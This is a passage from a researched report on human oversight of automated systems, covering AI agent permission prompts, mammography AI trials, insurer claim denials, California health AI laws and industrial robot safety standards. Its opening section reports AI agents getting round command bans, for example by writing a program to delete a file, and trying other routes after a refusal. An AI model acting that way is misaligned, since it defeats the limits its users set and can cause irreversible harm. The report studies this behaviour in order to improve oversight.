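Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including cases of actual damage and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. Bans often fail, because an agent that cannot use the standard command for deleting a file may write a short program that deletes it. Requests for permission can fail because even an attentive person cannot catch an error that the screen does not show. For example, a command may appear only to assemble some software, with no sign that a malicious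 component will read a private login key. In 40% of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover from the harm, the user could not. These figures do not show how often agents cause damage, because people post about disasters more readily than about uneventful use.

When approval requests come too often, people stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Users then either approve everything or turn the requests off, a setting known as "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). Both remove the human decision point, but in the first case the records still show a person approving each step.

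Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide what an AI agent may do. Participants were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, and drew firmer lines around sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the stakes. These criteria are sensible, but participants were describing their own habits and may behave differently under pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the person may only have been tired. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one command may try another way to do the same thing.

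In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far as they came up. Some participants wrote rules in advance about which consequences to permit, and their rules blocked even less than approval of each action or automatic review by another model. Writing rules in advance requires people to foresee problems, which seems to be harder than recognising them.

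Supervision is also unpopular. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. People had usually got what mattered to them when they wrote about what the agent had delivered, but mostly had not when they wrote about supervising it. Reddit users are not typical office workers, but their complaints help explain why people switch the requests off.

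One check in the right place may be more useful than many checks. If each step of a task has a 2% chance of going wrong, a 30-step task has only about a 55% chance of finishing without an error. A person who checks only at the end may have to redo nearly all of it, while checking every ten steps limits the rework to ten steps, provided that each check finds the error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that places checks by balancing the time people spend on them against the time lost by finding errors late. They tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

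The study measured speed and preference among people who were expecting errors. It did not test whether they would stop a harmful action after weeks of uneventful approvals. Zhou and colleagues also designed the model for agents that failed most long tasks. As agents become more reliable, fewer checks will save more time than they take.

Asking a person to approve an action that can't be undone can be worthwhile even if only one request in a thousand is dangerous, because refusing a harmless command wastes a few seconds, while approving the wrong one might erase a year of work. This is a reason to ask about irreversible actions and make the others reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does much of this. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, and asks during the task only about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded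 as often as before with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But the final review is also a human decision point, and a tired user can accept a long list of changes without checking it, just as they can with a single command.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Many recommended remedies have little evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it examined mostly proposed training, transparency or human oversight as principles, without assessing how well they worked.

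One remedy is to make people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 along with two other ways of making people think first, such as having them wait for the AI's suggestion. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when they only received explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Employees are therefore likely to complain about such a design and try to get round it. The Danish recruiters did well in the opposite order, starting with the AI's list and then doing their own search. In both arrangements, the person does some of the work without the AI.

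Another approach is to hide the output when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers calculated that withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the cases in which clinicians followed it into an error, but also 3.2% of the cases in which it corrected them. The total number of mistakes would have fallen only from 290 to 265. They estimated this from existing readings and did not rerun the test. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with hospital clinicians, found that withholding uncertain predictions also increased false negatives, or missed cases, which may be the worst kind of error in medicine.

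Explaining an AI's predictions has helped reviewers catch its errors less than hoped. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 experiment in which clinicians who received predictions from a deliberately biased AI were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations of the predictions raised this to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations may still help a worker contest a decision, but an employer should not count on them to make a reviewer more alert.

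Paying for accuracy had no effect in the emissions experiment, where the best 10% of workers could earn a bonus of £0.75. The sum may have been too small, or the task may have been too hard for extra effort to matter. Accountability has worked better. In a laboratory study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for is important. A benefits caseworker who must justify only disagreements with the tool is safest agreeing with it. An employer could instead inspect a random sample of approvals and refusals.

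Evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Some checks still seem to require more time, because a reviewer can't consult a personnel file in thirty seconds. In AI-assisted hiring, *Check the box!* found that the quality of decisions depended on how thoroughly people verified the system's output. But doubling the time for each case may bring little improvement if the employer changes nothing else.

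Planted test cases are useful mainly for measuring reviewers' performance. Airports project images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. An employer could similarly slip invented cases with known answers into a manager's queue and remove them before they affect anyone. The mammogram and emissions experiments both worked this way, so the researchers knew what people had missed. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, 1,000 real cases contain about ten errors, too few to judge a reviewer by. Fifty planted errors and fifty planted correct cases would give a rough estimate of the catch rate and show whether the reviewer overturns far too many correct recommendations. Distinguishing a false-overturn rate of 1% from one of 3% would take many more correct cases. Planting might also keep reviewers alert, since people tend to miss more targets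 when targets are rare.

### Value beyond accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that this arithmetic leaves out dignity and accountability. The child protection trial suggests they could also object that the system may be predicting the wrong thing. Its algorithm predicted which children would enter foster care, but the social workers had to decide which children a visit would help, and they also appear to have considered fairness between families. A team that ignored a high score might therefore have made the right decision, even if it looked wrong by the algorithm's measure.

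Both points are good reasons to keep people involved, but neither justifies hurried approvals. Someone who approves forty dismissals in a morning does not listen to anyone or reconsider what the software is for. In the example with an error rate of 1%, universal review also added nearly 24 errors per 1,000 decisions, each of which would affect somebody. Lawmakers may reasonably accept these errors for the sake of dignity or accountability, but they should know roughly how many to expect.

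Review on request can sometimes give people a hearing while introducing fewer new errors than reviewing every decision, because people who have suffered an error are more likely to complain. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that half of the people affected by those errors ask for a review, along with 2% of everyone else. The reviewer then sees about 25 cases, of which five (20%) are wrong. The manager from the first example would have raised the total from 10 errors to 33.7 by reviewing everything, but reduces it to about 7.6 by reviewing only these cases. This does not help the five people who were wronged and did not complain, and those who did complain may have lost their pay while they waited.

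## Breast screening: AI sorts the scans and radiologists decide

Most organised breast screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. Reviewing scans only on request would not work, because a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed has no reason to ask for a review. If either radiologist finds the mammogram suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* explains. Double reading improves accuracy and keeps recalls low, but it takes a lot of time when radiologists are scarce, and most of that time goes on healthy women's scans.

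### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a screening programme could reserve the second radiologist for the scans most likely to show cancer. A commercial AI system, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. The number of readers was the only decision the software made by itself. It also marked suspicious areas, but a radiologist still had to read every scan, and only radiologists decided whom to recall.

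Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. They published the results in three stages, and *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures from the first two. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, against 5.1 with double reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Radiologists with AI recalled 2.2% of women, against 2.0% with double reading, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 with double reading, a 29% increase that is unlikely to be due to chance, and the reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI.

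In the final stage, researchers counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group. The results per 10,000 women are as follows.

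| Per 10,000 women | Two radiologists for every scan | AI decides between one and two |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists, without consensus meetings | 20,000 | About 11,200 |
| Cancers found at screening | 50 | 64 |
| False alarms | About 150 | About 150 |
| Interval cancers | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

About 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25% under double reading.

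Allegretto reported in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The estimate is correct, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show only that the interval cancer rate under the new arrangement was no more than 20% higher. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement narrowly met that standard. That range equals six fewer to three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

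Radiologists with AI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, but only about two fewer appeared afterwards. If these estimates are right, most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared later and been harder to treat, while others might never have caused illness, which is called overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, its senior researcher, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute for mortality. The counts are small but encouraging, as the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer at stage T2 or above (38 against 48), which are usually larger than two centimetres.

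### Why the arrangement may have worked

The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it cannot show how much each feature contributed. The scores probably mattered. In the comparison of Transpara versions, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed. Second readers in MASAI therefore concentrated on the scans where cancer was most likely, including some that two radiologists without AI might have passed as normal. But the other 55% of interval cancers scored 9 or lower, and under the MASAI rule only one person would have read those scans.

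The radiologists also had a narrow question to answer, whether an image justified more tests, and they could see the image themselves, whereas a manager may receive only a worker's score. They had trained to read mammograms without AI, so they could form their own view. False alarms did not increase, although experiments have found automation bias in radiologists and a high score could have led them to recall women needlessly. A low score might also have made a lone reader less careful, but the trial could not isolate this effect.

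Doctors eventually discover most mistakes in screening. Further tests confirm or rule out cancer in the women whom radiologists recall, and doctors can trace a later diagnosis back to the scan on which radiologists missed the cancer. Staff who know a programme's usual rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, can notice when a change raises it, although this takes years of data from tens of thousands of women. Few employers could do the same with dismissals, because they have no equivalent of a later diagnosis to show that the software was wrong about a worker.

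### Skill and other populations

MASAI recruited women for only twenty months, which is too short to show what happens to radiologists' skill. With 44% fewer readings, they get less practice, and new radiologists may never read many scans without the software's marks. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a possible loss of skill in colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Screening programmes could check for the same problem by having radiologists read a sample of scans without AI every year.

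The Swedish results also may not carry over to other populations and equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, where it ran without affecting anyone's care. The data differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold for a suspicious scan. Under the MASAI rule, such a shift would change the number of women who get a second reader without anyone deciding to change it. A software update can have the same effect, since a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening. Someone therefore has to check the threshold before each installation and update, a human decision point that comes before any scan.

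### Scans that no radiologist reads

MASAI saved time by removing most second readings. To save much more, a programme would have to leave some scans unread. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. The same version of Transpara labelled scans as normal if they scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every scan also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same women.

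The software cleared 19,917 scans by itself and cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The AI method found 228 cancers (73 per 10,000 women), compared with 198 (63 per 10,000) for double reading. But it raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set as acceptable. That meant 70 more recalls per 10,000 women, about 60 of them false alarms.

According to OncoDaily's summary of the same name, double reading missed 54 cancers that the AI method found, and the AI method missed 24 that double reading found. Two radiologists had examined 13 of those 24 with AI support. The other 11 were among the scans that the software had cleared, about one in every 1,800 cleared scans. In a real programme, nobody would have looked at those 11.

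The increase in detection must have come from the scans that radiologists read with AI, because a scan that nobody reads cannot add to the cancers found. The higher rate therefore does not show that clearing scans unread is harmless. Clearing the rest missed up to 11 known cancers, but it meant that no radiologist had to read nearly 20,000 scans. Health services short of radiologists might reasonably accept that trade-off, but they would need to know how many interval cancers followed, which this design could not show, and decide who is accountable to a woman whose scan no person saw. Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for research on the legal and safety questions, as Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

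Other researchers have studied AI with less human review. AuntMinnie reported in 2023 that a Swedish team led by Karin Dembrower found that AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine AI with human readers, describes designs in which AI clears 20% to 70% of scans without a human reading them, and one in which the software also automatically recalls the women with the highest scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an autonomous system for diabetic eye disease screening met the US regulator's targets in a trial of 900 people, with no specialist checking its results. Several breast screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI in some form, and ScienceBlog lists further randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK.

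### A doctor's approval in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing denials without carrying out this review. Cigna's PXDX system, a simple algorithm much older than today's AI, compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Former employees said that the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches without opening patients' files. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctors therefore spent about 100 hours on claims that would have taken 25,000 hours to review at five minutes each.

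These doctors were as well qualified as many careful reviewers, but they had neither the patient's file nor the time to read it. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would never have been discovered. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

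Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny care, because patients have already had the treatment. Those patients can still face an unexpected bill. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each by hand would require many more doctors. If the system's list was nearly always right, doctors who signed in a hurry may have done little damage, but they exercised none of the medical judgement the law required.

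### SB 1120 and the insurer's doctor

Reports of wrongful denials by algorithms alarmed California state senator Josh Becker, and patients brought class actions against the insurers UnitedHealthcare and Humana, according to Pluribus News. RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare* notes that Becker's bill, SB 1120 (the Physicians Make Decisions Act), took effect on 1 January 2025.

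California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) adds that AI, algorithms and other software tools may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. The clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances, so a clinician who signed fifty denials in ten seconds could not meet the standard. By contrast, SB 947, the state's law on dismissals, lets the reviewer choose what to look at. SB 1120 covers simple matching lists as well as AI, and it also applies to treatment the patient has already received. Software may still approve claims by itself, which is sensible because an approval takes nothing from the patient.

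The insurer must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. The insurer has five business days to decide on planned care once it has the necessary information, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. If the clinician does nothing, the regulator can penalise the insurer for missing the deadline, but the law does not make approval automatic, so the patient keeps waiting.

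Regulators can inspect the software and must examine compliance during their periodic surveys of health plans. A good place to start is the number of denials per doctor, since the law sets no minimum review time. At Cigna, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

### AB 1979 and the clinic

SB 1120 applies to insurers, and from 1 January 2027 AB 1979 will also restrict how California's hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use AI. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) bars them from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for a licensed professional, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. It also requires them to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. It exempts reminders, appointment booking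 and routine record-keeping.

Earlier drafts of the bill demanded more. The April version banned clinical decisions based solely on AI output and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Legislators then replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise" and later, in a single amendment, added "reasonable steps" and removed the ban on decisions based solely on AI (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). The result resembles Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which protects the power to disagree with a system but does not require anyone to examine each case. The bill's ban on independent AI still requires a professional to take some part, but a clinic might argue that a quick approval is enough. The bill's author, Mia Bonta, had warned that a human in the loop is "not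 a panacea", in a statement the Medical Board quotes.

It is unclear whether the law prohibits anything that clinics do now. Neither Bonta's office nor the California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, gave an example, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* ("New California law bars AI from performing medical tasks independently; professionals must decide"). A dispute at Kaiser Permanente, a large health group, could test the law. In July a health workers' union complained to regulators that an algorithm there recommended levels of mental health care without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser says its clinicians make all decisions about care.

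A Californian clinic could adopt the MASAI arrangement, because a radiologist reads every scan. It probably could not adopt the Spanish one, because declaring a mammogram normal is a diagnosis, and only a licensed person may diagnose patients in the state. The law might therefore block a method that found more cancers than double reading, while allowing a radiologist to approve the software's result after a glance. Caution is reasonable until someone has counted the interval cancers among women whose scans nobody reads. If the evidence is favorable, legislators should reconsider whether the ban should apply to screening.

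Medical boards can discipline doctors who break the law and seek court orders against the unlicensed practice of medicine. But Newsom vetoed a related bill, AB 2575, which would have prohibited retaliation against health workers for following or overriding an AI system. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a professional should have overridden the output. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Newsom considered the bill's standard of proof impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the expertise to judge medical care. A developer can therefore still try to blame a nurse for missing its software's mistake, even if the hospital gave the nurse no time to look for it.

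## Industrial robots and people in one workspace

A factory worker beside a moving robot may have less than half a second to step back, so engineers have to settle most safety questions before anyone switches the robot on and rely on sensors and brakes for the most urgent ones. Their main guide is ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition in February 2025, the first major revision since 2011.

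The standard is voluntary, but companies that sell in Europe have a good reason to follow it. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU recognised the new edition on 7 September 2026. Authorities now presume that a company following the new edition complies with the parts of EU machinery law that the edition covers.

### The manufacturer and the integrator

Part 1 of the standard applies to the robot's manufacturer and treats the robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm without a tool or a task cannot do anything. The manufacturer has to give the arm ways to stop, limit its speed and prevent an unexpected start, and has to measure how long the arm takes to stop and how far it moves in that time. Part 2 applies to the integrator, the firm that fits the tool, programs the task and arranges the surrounding equipment. The integrator has to assess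 the risks of that installation, add any scanners or fences it needs, and give the factory a handbook that explains the installation's limits.

Many factories buy the equipment and integrate it themselves. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, warns that they may not think Part 2 applies to them. It does, because its requirements apply to whoever integrates the equipment. Nelson Shea, who led the standard's working group and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots, adds that the new edition requires the robot itself to have more than 20 safety functions, while the old one required only a few.

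The revision also incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), most of this material went into Part 2 because collaboration, in which people and a robot work in the same space at the same time, depends on the whole application and not on the robot alone. A light, slow arm may be harmless until someone programs it to carry sheet metal with a sharp edge. For the same reason, the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and treats only applications as collaborative.

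### Three ways to share a space

In hand-guided control, a worker steers the robot's arm by a handle while the arm carries the load, such as a car door being moved into place for fitting. The worker decides every movement, so the robot is much like an ordinary tool.

In speed and separation monitoring, scanners or cameras measure the distance between the person and the robot. The robot slows down or stops before the two can touch.

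Power and force limiting permits contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or squeeze, so these robots usually work without a fence. The limits depend on whether the person can move away, as when a robot pushes an upper arm aside, or is trapped, as when it pins a hand against a table. ISO/TS 15066 allowed at most 140 newtons on a trapped hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that in a passing knock. Its pressure limits came from an experiment at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. The integrator has to check pressure as well as force, because a sharp corner concentrates even a modest force on a small patch of skin.

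### Calculating a safe distance

For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator has to work out how close a person may come before the robot must begin to stop. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the person and the robot move straight towards each other:

S = h × (r + b) + v × r + d + a

Here h is the person's speed, r is the time the system takes to react, b is the time the robot takes to brake, v is the robot's speed, and d is its braking distance. The allowances, a, cover the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it, and errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

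Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.20 metres.

- The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot is still.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- Braking takes another 0.15 metres.
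- With the allowances of 0.20 metres, the total is 1.09 metres.

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. A slower robot shortens the distance mainly because it stops sooner, which gives the person less time to keep walking. If the robot brakes equally hard at every speed, the figures are as follows.

| Robot's speed | Braking time | Braking distance | Required separation |
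|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.15 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.04 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.01 m | 0.51 m |

Halving the speed saves 40 centimetres, but the robot takes about twice as long over each movement. Integrators often compromise by letting it run fast while nobody is near and slowing it in stages as someone approaches. Robot arms take longer to stop when they are heavily loaded or fully stretched out, so the integrator needs the manufacturer's measurements rather than a simple braking formula.

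The same arithmetic shows why a protective stop, which sensors trigger when someone comes too close, has to be automatic. From 1.09 metres apart, the person and the robot would meet in about 0.4 seconds. If the factory instead relied on a colleague with a hand over the stop button, who needed one second to notice the danger and press it, the required distance would grow to 3.43 metres. The colleague would also have to watch all day without a lapse. Bainbridge's argument for automatic responses to fast failures applies here.

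By default, the standard requires the protective stop to meet a higher reliability level than the emergency stop button, according to figures from IBF Solutions. Under the related standard for control systems, the protective stop's level corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the button's to less than three. An unnecessary stop interrupts production for a few seconds, but a worker could lose a hand if the machine fails to stop, so it makes sense to let it stop without human approval.

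### The decisions that people keep

The most far-reaching human decision comes before installation, when the integrator assesses the risks. The integrator has to anticipate, for example, that a worker might reach over a scanner to free a jammed part, and decide whether to remove the hazard, guard against it or warn about it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation ranks the options in that order. Warnings come last because they leave the worker to prevent the accident.

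People also select the operating mode. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, from the American standards body ANSI, describes an automatic mode, a reduced-speed manual mode and a high-speed manual mode, with a selector that locks in each position. A key or an access code can restrict the choice to trained staff. At reduced speed the arm may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, which gives a technician teaching it a new path some chance to get clear.

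In manual operation the technician usually holds an enabling switch. The common design has three positions, and the robot can move only while the switch is in the middle one. If the technician lets go or clenches a hand in fright, the robot stops. The technician therefore consents continuously by holding the switch, and fainting or dropping the control withdraws that consent. A manager with forty dismissals to approve consents to each with one click, and the approval stands even if the manager stops paying attention.

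Anyone nearby can press the emergency stop without authority or a written justification. The Regulation requires the button to work in every mode but describes it as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". It is useful for dangers that sensors do not detect, such as a smell of burning or a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor. Workers also use it for convenience, such as to shut the robot down at the end of a shift, and the new edition of the standard requires a separate normal stop partly to discourage this. The standard does not protect workers from supervisors who complain whenever work stops.

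Restarting deserves the most care. Under the Regulation, releasing the emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. Somebody must normally restart the machine deliberately after any stoppage. They must do this from a position where they can see that nobody is in danger, unless the controls prevent a start while someone is in the danger zone. A machine in automatic mode may restart on its own if this creates no hazard, so a robot that has paused for a passer-by can carry on when the person has gone.

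That exception is dangerous unless the sensors cover the whole area, including any space behind a machine where a mechanic might kneel. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, identified 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Most involved a stationary robot that struck someone while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. The count comes from a keyword search of death records, so it may be incomplete, and it does not show how many people worked near robots. But it suggests that the risk to people inside the cell deserves at least as much attention as the risk to people walking past. If false alarms stop the robot five times an hour, the operator may start pressing "restart" without looking, just as users of AI agents stop reading permission requests.

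### Assembling a pump

Suppose a factory assembles water pumps at a bench that one worker shares with a robot arm.

| Step | Robot | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries a 12-kilogram housing to the bench | Fetches the seal and the cable |
| 2 | Holds the housing still | Fits the seal and connects the cable |
| 3 | Drives eight screws slowly, with limited force | Keeps the cable out of the way |
| 4 | Withdraws | Turns the shaft by hand and accepts or rejects the pump |

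In the first step, the arm moves fast and a scanner enforces the separation distance. In the second, the controls check that the arm is standing still while the worker's hands are inside the housing. The third step allows contact, so the integrator has covered the tip of the screwdriver and measured how hard it can press on a finger. The worker makes the final judgement because feeling whether a shaft is stiff is easier than programming a robot to detect it.

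The worker can stop the robot, reject a pump and choose between programs that the integrator has tested, but cannot raise the speed or force limits. The Regulation prohibits operators and the machine itself from changing safety settings if the change could create a hazard. A production manager who wants faster screwdriving must ask whoever is responsible for the integration, because a faster arm hits harder. That person must reassess the risk and repeat the measurements. If the factory's own engineers make the change, their work must meet Part 2's requirements.

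Management can also decide next year that the robot should fit the seal. The standard requires a new risk assessment but gives the worker no say in who does which task, although a works council or a union contract may. If software assigns the steps to workers according to their individual behaviour, it is a high-risk employment system under the EU AI Act, even though the robot is not directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties.

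What starts the next pump affects the worker's day more than how the steps are allocated. A robot that delivers a housing every 70 seconds sets the pace, whereas one that waits for the worker to press a button lets the worker take longer over an awkward cable. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce strain on operators, including by "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" and avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration. They must also consider the stress of sharing a space with a machine. These duties bind the manufacturer, however, and an employer can defeat the purpose of the button by setting a quota of fifty pumps an hour.

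Research on injuries gives some support to both the hopes and the fears about robots. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues found that US areas with more exposure to industrial robots had fewer workplace injuries, with about 1.2 fewer per 100 workers a year for each standard deviation of exposure. Robots presumably took over some of the heavy and dangerous work. In 2020, the US news organisation Reveal reported that serious injuries were about 50% more common in Amazon warehouses with robots, where the company expected some workers to pick up to 400 items an hour instead of about 100. A later study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses but many more minor ones. The two sources disagree about severe injuries, but both link the robots to faster, more repetitive work. Amazon's robots mostly brought shelves to people, so the injuries came largely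 from the pace rather than from collisions, and a separation distance would not have prevented them.

Robots may also reduce workers' autonomy. Using surveys from 20 European countries, Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev found that workers in industries that adopted more robots reported somewhat less autonomy and less meaning in their work. Industry averages cannot show whether a button at the bench would have helped, but trying one would cost little.

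### Machinery leaves the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change as the machine learns. Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If its software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data about the software's safety decisions and keep that data for a year.

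Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories need an outside assessment, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, complains that lawmakers cut the list from 25 categories during negotiations. The meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, asks whether it covers models that stop changing after training, as most models in use do. If the term excludes such models, the manufacturer of a camera system that recognises people and stops a robot may be able to approve its own product.

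In July 2026, the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules also removed machinery from their direct application. The Act would otherwise have added further duties for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final articles still apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

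The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists what the Commission has to carry over. The list includes the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight under Article 14, as well as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It omits Article 26, which requires employers to assign oversight to competent people with authority and support. General EU workplace safety law still requires employers to assess risks and train their staff, but it does not expressly require anyone to have the authority to overrule an AI system.

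Manufacturers wanted the change because they would otherwise have had to comply with two overlapping laws. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized firm, based on a report by the German AI Association and a venture capital firm's institute. The German machine builders' association VDMA also pressed for the change, but it would have preferred the original law to a complicated compromise, which it warned during the negotiations could cause more confusion.

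European trade union leaders set out the opposing case in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The leaders argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, and that even if manufacturers follow the Act's technical standards in the meantime, no law guarantees the same protection.

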